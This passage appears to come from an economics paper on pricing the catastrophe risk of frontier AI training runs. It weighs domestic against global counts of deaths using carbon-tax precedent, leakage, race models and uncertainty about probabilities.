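Canada is the clearest case of a country following the American carbon value. It had long used the US working group's estimates, and in 2016 Canada and Mexico agreed to align their methods with Washington's. The International Monetary Fund also used the American numbers in its policy reviews. Germany and Sweden worked out their own values, about $167 a tonne for 2030, more than three times the American one. Howard and Schwartz infer that these governments were counting damage worldwide, since a national figure would be far lower.

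Britain can't have been following the American working group, because its environment department was publishing estimates for carbon and methane in 2005, five years before the group produced any. In 2009 Britain switched to valuing carbon by the cost of meeting its own emissions targets, so its figure no longer depended on whose damage was counted.

Taxes are better evidence than published estimates, since a government can publish a high number without charging it. By early 2017, Howard and Schwartz found carbon taxes or permit prices above a rough domestic share of the damage in many places, including Costa Rica, Estonia and South Korea, though they acknowledge that some of these governments may simply have wanted revenue. The exceptions were China, India and Japan (outside Tokyo), whose prices were arguably at or below their domestic share. These countries were among the world's largest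 emitters, so cuts there would have benefited Americans the most.

Howard and Schwartz also calculate that the carbon policies foreign governments already had in place saved Americans between $60 billion and $231 billion in five years. Those sums include all of the policies, whatever the reasons for them. Obama said that China had become serious about its emissions only because it saw the United States acting, but he was announcing his own power-plant rules at the time, so he was not a neutral source.

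A better test came in 2017, when the first Trump administration switched to a domestic value. If Canada, Germany and Britain had been copying American policy, they should have cut their own values too, but they did not. Canada kept its global figures and in 2023 adopted the higher estimates that EPA had just drafted. Germany's environment agency recommended €180 a tonne in 2018, and Britain raised its values sharply in 2021. The retreat that Howard and Schwartz feared didn't happen, at least in these countries. But governments that ignored the American number when it fell were probably not responding to it when it was high. Canada's use of free American research is also quite different from cutting emissions to reciprocate American action.

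There is less evidence from after the United States withdrew its estimates in 2025. Canada's government ended its consumer carbon charge that April, but this followed a long domestic fight over the cost of living, and the government kept its carbon price on large industrial emitters.

Reciprocity may work better for AI than for carbon. Few countries host developers near the frontier, so a coalition of two or three governments could cover most of the risk.

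### When the work moves abroad

Leakage is the share of a reduction in one country that is undone because the activity moves or grows elsewhere. If a tax lowers the risk from development at home, and a share L of that development moves to equally careful developers abroad, then:

Fall in world risk = (1 − L) × fall in home risk

Foreign developers may be more or less careful than domestic ones. If a run abroad is k times as dangerous as the one it replaces, the multiplier becomes 1 − kL, and the tax raises world risk when k is greater than 1/L. If leakage (L) is 0.3, foreign developers would have to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous for this to happen. If it is 0.9, they would only have to be 12 per cent more dangerous.

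The table applies this to each base-case run that an American tax stops. A negative figure means that the tax adds to the danger.

| Leakage (L) | Danger of a run abroad | World deaths avoided | Value, domestic count | Value, income-adjusted global count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8,200 | $3.4 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 0.3 | Same | 5,740 | $2.4 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 0.3 | Double | 3,280 | $1.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
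| 0.9 | Same | 820 | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 0.9 | Double | −6,560 | −$2.7 billion | −$10.6 billion |

Leakage shrinks both counts by the same proportion. If a foreign rival replaces the American run and takes its profit, the United States loses all of the profit but gains only part of the safety, so the charge should fall in proportion. With leakage of 0.9, even the income-adjusted global count justifies a charge of only $1.3 billion, less than the domestic charge without leakage. Leakage would reduce the charge by less if the global count also included the foreign rival's profit.

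Nobody has measured L for AI. Economists' simulations of carbon policy in rich countries mostly put leakage between 5 and 25 per cent, and much of that leakage comes from steel and cement plants, which are harder to move than computation. Faivre and Cen list leakage among the limits of any AI tax and warn that companies might seek out the lowest tax rate, including by running their computation offshore.

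A high charge also causes more leakage than a low one. Suppose moving a run abroad would cost its developer $6 billion in delay, lost staff and new buildings. Under a charge of $3.4 billion, nobody moves. Under a charge of $13.3 billion, a developer whose run would earn $20 billion leaves, because it would keep $14 billion abroad and $6.7 billion at home. The run is as dangerous as before, and the Treasury collects nothing from it. The high charge does stop runs that would earn less than $6 billion, but a $6 billion charge would stop them too, so raising the charge above the cost of moving prevents no more runs. Real developers face different moving costs, so the limit would be less sharp in practice. The limit applies to either count, but a charge based on global deaths is much more likely to exceed it. A tax abroad would raise the limit by the amount of that tax, which gives the United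 States another reason to want other countries to follow.

Washington can also make it harder for developers to move abroad. Advanced chips are scarce, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to them, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such limits slow leakage to China, but not to friendly countries that can buy the same chips. Congress could also tax every model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it, much as the European Union charges importers for the carbon in steel and cement. A developer that moved abroad would then still owe tax if it sold to Americans. The tax would not cover models never sold in the United States, though these could still kill Americans.

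### How rivals react when one developer stops

In the leakage formula, each run adds a separate risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume instead that the danger depends only on the most advanced technology. In their model, two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good. Until both have stopped, a disaster can wipe out all future profits. They note that the two players could also be countries, such as the United States and China.

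On this assumption the danger continues as long as one rival carries on, but in the model a tax that stops only American developers can still help. Each firm compares the proportional gain in profit from one more step with the chance of disaster that the step brings. The gain is larger when the firms are level, since a small lead then wins many customers. A firm that is well ahead has less to gain, so it stops sooner.

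In one of their examples, the disaster rate is 0.2 × e^(0.4t) per unit of time. Solving it for two firms that stay level, whose gain from continuing is a constant 0.8, shows that both stop at about t = 3.5, when the disaster rate reaches that gain. If a tax in one country had held its firm at the starting point, the foreign rival's gain from continuing would be 0.3 + 1/(e^t + 1), which shrinks as the rival pulls ahead, and the rival would stop at about t = 1.9. The tax would cut the chance of a disaster before development ends from 78 per cent to 44 per cent without any foreign cooperation, because the rival would have less reason to race. These rates are invented and vastly higher than the risk in the base case.

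That result depends on each side seeing immediately when the other has stopped. If firms learn this slowly, the first to stop loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and both may race until disaster. If they learn it fast enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither firm gains by changing its own plan. A tax works better here than a company's private promise because everyone can read the law, although a foreign government might suspect secret exemptions for military work. Learning quickly also tempts each side to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

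Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. They become very unlikely to race forever only when trust is high. An American tax might reassure China about American developers without giving Americans any information about Chinese developers.

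Work that moves abroad could also be more dangerous than the work it replaces. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and the speed that might make them first to build artificial general intelligence. In the model, spreading a fixed amount of resources over more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed and raises the risk of doom. An American tax that drove work from one large laboratory to several smaller foreign ones would therefore raise k, while a tax that left fewer developers in the race would lower it.

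The tax payment matters too, because it takes money that a developer might have spent on speed or safety. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but can raise or lower the risk depending on market size. A flat tax on computing power could therefore make the surviving developers more or less careful, whereas a charge based on each run's risk would still reward safety.

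### What the United States and China have agreed

China's response matters most to an American tax, because no other foreign country has as many developers close to the frontier. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange by November. They also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's name for AI.

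On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a useful first step toward matching taxes, since two governments can't compare their charges until they measure risk in similar ways.

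On 19 November, before meeting Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything to "control or stifle" AI, according to *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026). That position would rule out a joint tax and, read literally, an American one.

Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military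 systems. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims a wider deal but doesn't describe the guardrails, and the other accounts don't mention them.

The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that in early December the two leaders were days from their fourth meeting of the year, and their armed forces were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The two governments have announced no limit on the size of training runs and no price on their risk. A self-interested American government would for now have to set r close to zero, which leaves the charge at $3.4 billion before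 any reduction for leakage.

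## When the choice of count changes the decision

A developer will go ahead with a training run if the run is worth more to it than the charge, so the choice of count changes the decision only when the run's value lies between the domestic and global charges. At the base-case risk of one in a million, a run worth $10 billion would go ahead under the US domestic charge of $3.4 billion but not under the global charge of $82 billion, which applies the US value per death worldwide.

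The income-adjusted global charge of $13.3 billion also stops the run, but only narrowly. With the lowest value of a statistical life (VSL) that the Department of Health and Human Services uses, $6.6 million, the charge falls to $8.8 billion and the run goes ahead. Leakage of 30 per cent would lower the $13.3 billion charge to $9.3 billion, and the run would also go ahead.

| Added chance that everyone dies | US domestic charge | Global charge, income-adjusted | Global charge, US value | Does a $10 billion run go ahead? |
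|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $3.4 million | $13.3 million | $82 million | Under every count |
| 1 in 5 million | $0.7 billion | $2.7 billion | $16.4 billion | Unless every death has the US value |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | $13.3 billion | $82 billion | Only under the domestic count |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $1.3 trillion | $8.2 trillion | Under no count |

### The band of risk in which the count matters

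Write B for what the run is worth to its developer, p for the probability it adds, and H for the money value of the harm if the catastrophe happened. The charge is p × H, so the run goes ahead if p is less than B ÷ H. H depends on the count. It is $3.4 quadrillion for Americans alone, and for everyone it is either $13.3 quadrillion or $82 quadrillion. The two counts lead to different decisions when:

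B ÷ H_global < p < B ÷ H_domestic

The upper end of this band divided by the lower end equals H_global ÷ H_domestic, which is also the ratio between the two charges. B cancels, so a more valuable run raises both ends in the same proportion. For the $10 billion run, the upper end is about 1 in 340,000. The lower end is 1 in 1.3 million with income-adjusted values, a ratio of 3.9, and 1 in 8.2 million with the US value for everyone, a ratio of 24.

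The band is much wider for a small country. A country of 400,000 people that counted only its own deaths, at $10 million each, would let the $10 billion run go ahead at any risk below 1 in 400. Counting everyone's deaths at the same value would stop the run at any risk above 1 in 8.2 million, so the choice of count would decide the outcome in nearly every realistic case.

For a disaster confined to a low-income region, the band has no upper end, because the US domestic charge is zero at any probability. If the disaster would kill 10 million people, a global count that values each death at the US figure stops the $10 billion run once the run adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of it. With income-adjusted values, the run can add a 1 per cent chance and still go ahead, because the charge is only $8.9 billion.

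A global count can produce a lower charge than a domestic one if it puts a low enough value on each death. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reviews a book in which the federal judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. According to the magazine Reason, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million a life plus $300 trillion for suffering. Mises Daily, which is hostile to his method, gives his figure for human extinction as $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive. The Harvard Crimson reports that he declined to multiply $7 million by the world's population because the VSL is much lower in poor countries. But 86 million Americans at $7 million each come to $600 trillion, so his extinction figure can't count every American at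 $7 million.

### When the developer can buy safety

The band applies to a developer that can only run or stop. The count also affects how much a developer spends on safety, as the earlier example of a $3 billion safeguard showed. Suppose each $1 billion spent on testing and containment removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk. The developer keeps spending until another dollar on safety saves only a dollar of tax. Here, that happens when the remaining tax is $1 billion, whichever deaths the government counts.

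| Count | Spending on safety | Tax still due | Remaining risk | Expected deaths worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US domestic | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 2,400 |
| Global, income-adjusted | $2.6 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 13.3 million | 620 |
| Global, US value | $4.4 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 82 million | 100 |

The $10 billion run now goes ahead in every row, but it is 24 times as dangerous under the domestic count as under the global count at the US value. The rate at which spending reduces risk is invented, and a real tax office would have to recognise each safety improvement before lowering the tax. But if safety spending works at all well, the count affects how carefully developers train their models more than whether they train them.

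### Public spending that passes a domestic test

The same band also applies to government spending to reduce catastrophe risk. The package that Shulman and Thornley assess includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. It would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would bring Americans the $646 billion of benefits calculated earlier. The package passes the domestic test because those benefits exceed its cost by at least $246 billion.

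Shulman and Thornley can't directly measure the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours in 2025, differing only in what we don't know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. From published estimates, including 10 per cent for AI, they put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17 per cent or more over a century. That is about 1.85 per cent a decade, so the package has to remove only about a twentieth of the risk in a decade.

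On their figures, the package passes on a domestic count if it cuts the risk by more than 0.062 points. An income-adjusted global count would lower that threshold to about 0.016 points, and using the US value for everyone would lower it to about 0.003. The count would change the decision only if the package cut the risk by much less than they expect. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1. At 0.5 points, with the Transportation Department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit to Americans is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

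Shulman and Thornley consider the $1 trillion measure too expensive for the United States alone, but it would pass a cost-benefit test that counted everyone at income-adjusted values. The total benefit would be about $2.5 trillion, though Americans would end up $354 billion worse off if they paid the whole cost. They would avoid that loss in a coalition if other countries contributed at least $354 billion, for a benefit worth about $1.9 trillion to those countries. With the less cautious value of a statistical life and discount rate, the measure is worth $1.6 trillion to Americans and passes even the domestic test.

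Shulman and Thornley nevertheless see a case for counting foreign deaths. They say saving foreign lives is morally important, and note that the Biden administration already counted harm to foreigners in its carbon estimates, which changed the balance of costs and benefits for major decisions. They also think protecting other countries could help Washington persuade them to share the cost. Their package doesn't depend on these arguments, because it passes a cost-benefit test that counts only American lives.

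### What people would pay to protect themselves

Jones asks what share of income people should spend on reducing AI risk if each person values only their own life. In his model, everyone in a group pays the same share and everyone benefits. They give up some consumption now and improve their chance of surviving to enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending is at its best level when:

Share spent ÷ share consumed = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

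Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent, and the value of life is expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. Using low figures for effectiveness (0.01), risk (1 per cent) and the value of life (180), Jones gets 1.8 per cent.

Jones's fuller model allows for diminishing returns. At baseline, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. He explains in his slides that spending a whole year's output would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. People would still choose to spend 15.8 per cent of their income each year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67 per cent. If the starting risk is half as large, the share falls to 8.3 per cent.

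He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time until the danger arrives. The average share was 8.1 per cent, but 33.1 per cent of the simulations gave zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. When he raised the upper limit for the risk from 2 to 10 per cent, the average share rose to 20.7 per cent and the proportion of simulations giving zero fell to 12.8 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount was at least 1 per cent of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

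These shares don't depend much on whether the group is one country or the whole world, because a group twice as large has twice as many lives to protect and twice as many people paying. Incomes don't matter either if everyone's VSL is the same multiple of their income, as it is at an income elasticity of 1. But each per cent of income raises more money in a larger group. A world that pools its money has 3.9 times as much as the United States, so each person can pay a smaller share and still buy more safety. Gayer and Viscusi defend this matching of payers and beneficiaries, but here the group can be the whole world.

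The matching no longer holds when one country pays for everyone. The table uses Jones's baseline, but only the first row is his own result. The other rows change how many people pay or whose lives the payers count, on the assumption that a dollar buys as much safety wherever it comes from.

| Who pays | Whose lives count | Share of payers' income | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Americans | 15.8% | 0.67% |
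| Everyone | Everyone, income-adjusted | 9.6% | 0.54% |
| Americans | Everyone, income-adjusted | 30% | 0.56% |
| Americans | Everyone, US value | 48% | 0.52% |

If Americans alone paid to protect everyone, they would give up about three times the share of income they would pay into a worldwide fund, and would still be slightly less safe. Few voters would accept a tax of 30 per cent of income for a decade, let alone 48 per cent.

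### Uncertainty about the probability

Switching from a domestic to a global count multiplies the charge by 3.9 or 24 in the main cases. Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe can change the charge by much more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a probability of 75 per cent for 18 months of very rapid AI progress at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The paper's lower case is 25 per cent, and it describes both figures as scenario inputs, not estimates.

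A tax office would have to divide such a total among training runs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a way to do this using the cumulative hazard, a measure of danger that adds up over time. A probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P), which is 1.386 for 75 per cent and about 0.01 for Jones's 1 per cent. If 10,000 runs contributed equally, each would add about one in a million under Jones's total, which is the base-case figure, and about 139 in a million under the 75 per cent total. The higher figure would raise the domestic charge from $3.4 billion to about $470 billion.

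Nobody knows how many training runs there will be, and they won't all add the same amount of risk. The same paper separates the danger of keeping a powerful model for another month from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far the new model advances the frontier.

Older industries have official numbers for acceptable risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulators call a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards without stating a probability. Many also measure a model's marginal risk, the danger it adds compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines. This would matter a great deal for a tax,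 because a developer that used a competitor's existing model as its baseline could report almost no added risk.

Even physicists, with far better theories, have produced very wide ranges. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the argument that a particle collider on Long Island might create a form of matter that consumed the Earth. One group's upper limits on the risk over ten years ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. Kent stresses that these are limits, not estimates, and that the theoretical case against the danger was strong. But if a tax office had used them, the US domestic charge would have ranged from $34 billion down to $68,000.

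Suppose the office believes that a run adds between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10,000 to the probability of catastrophe, and considers each tenfold step in that range equally likely. For the $10 billion run, the choice of count then has about a 28 per cent chance of changing the decision if the office uses the US value of a life for everyone, and about a 12 per cent chance if it adjusts that value for income.

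The office still has to charge a single amount. The middle of its probability range is about 1 in 3 million, which gives a domestic charge of $1.1 billion, so the run goes ahead. The average is about 1 in 115,000 because the highest probabilities dominate it. That raises the domestic charge to $30 billion, and the run stops under every count. A charge for expected harm should use the average. Using the average instead of the middle multiplies the charge by about 27, slightly more than switching between any two counts would.

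The domestic and global counts differ whatever the probability of catastrophe. If the office sometimes overestimated that probability and sometimes underestimated it, some of the errors would cancel out over many runs, but leaving out foreign deaths would lower every charge.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that analysts, besides having poor estimates, can't even list the disasters that AI might cause. They propose that separate teams write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and losses of each. American insurers already do something similar for hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Scenarios this specific would also show where people would die, which analysts need to know to count domestic deaths.

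A developer could try to escape the band by presenting a safety analysis that puts the risk at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a government shouldn't accept that number as it stands. The analysis gives the probability of catastrophe only if its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

(risk if sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if flawed × chance it is flawed)

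Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of both is then one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. Ord and colleagues consider one in a thousand an optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw, because a study of medical journals suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

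This correction raises the domestic charge on the $10 billion run from $3.4 million to about $3.4 billion. The income-adjusted global charge rises to about $13.3 billion, so whether the run goes ahead depends on which count is used. A second, independent safety argument as reliable as the first would bring the risk back to about two in a billion. The run would then go ahead under every count, with a charge of at most $164 million.
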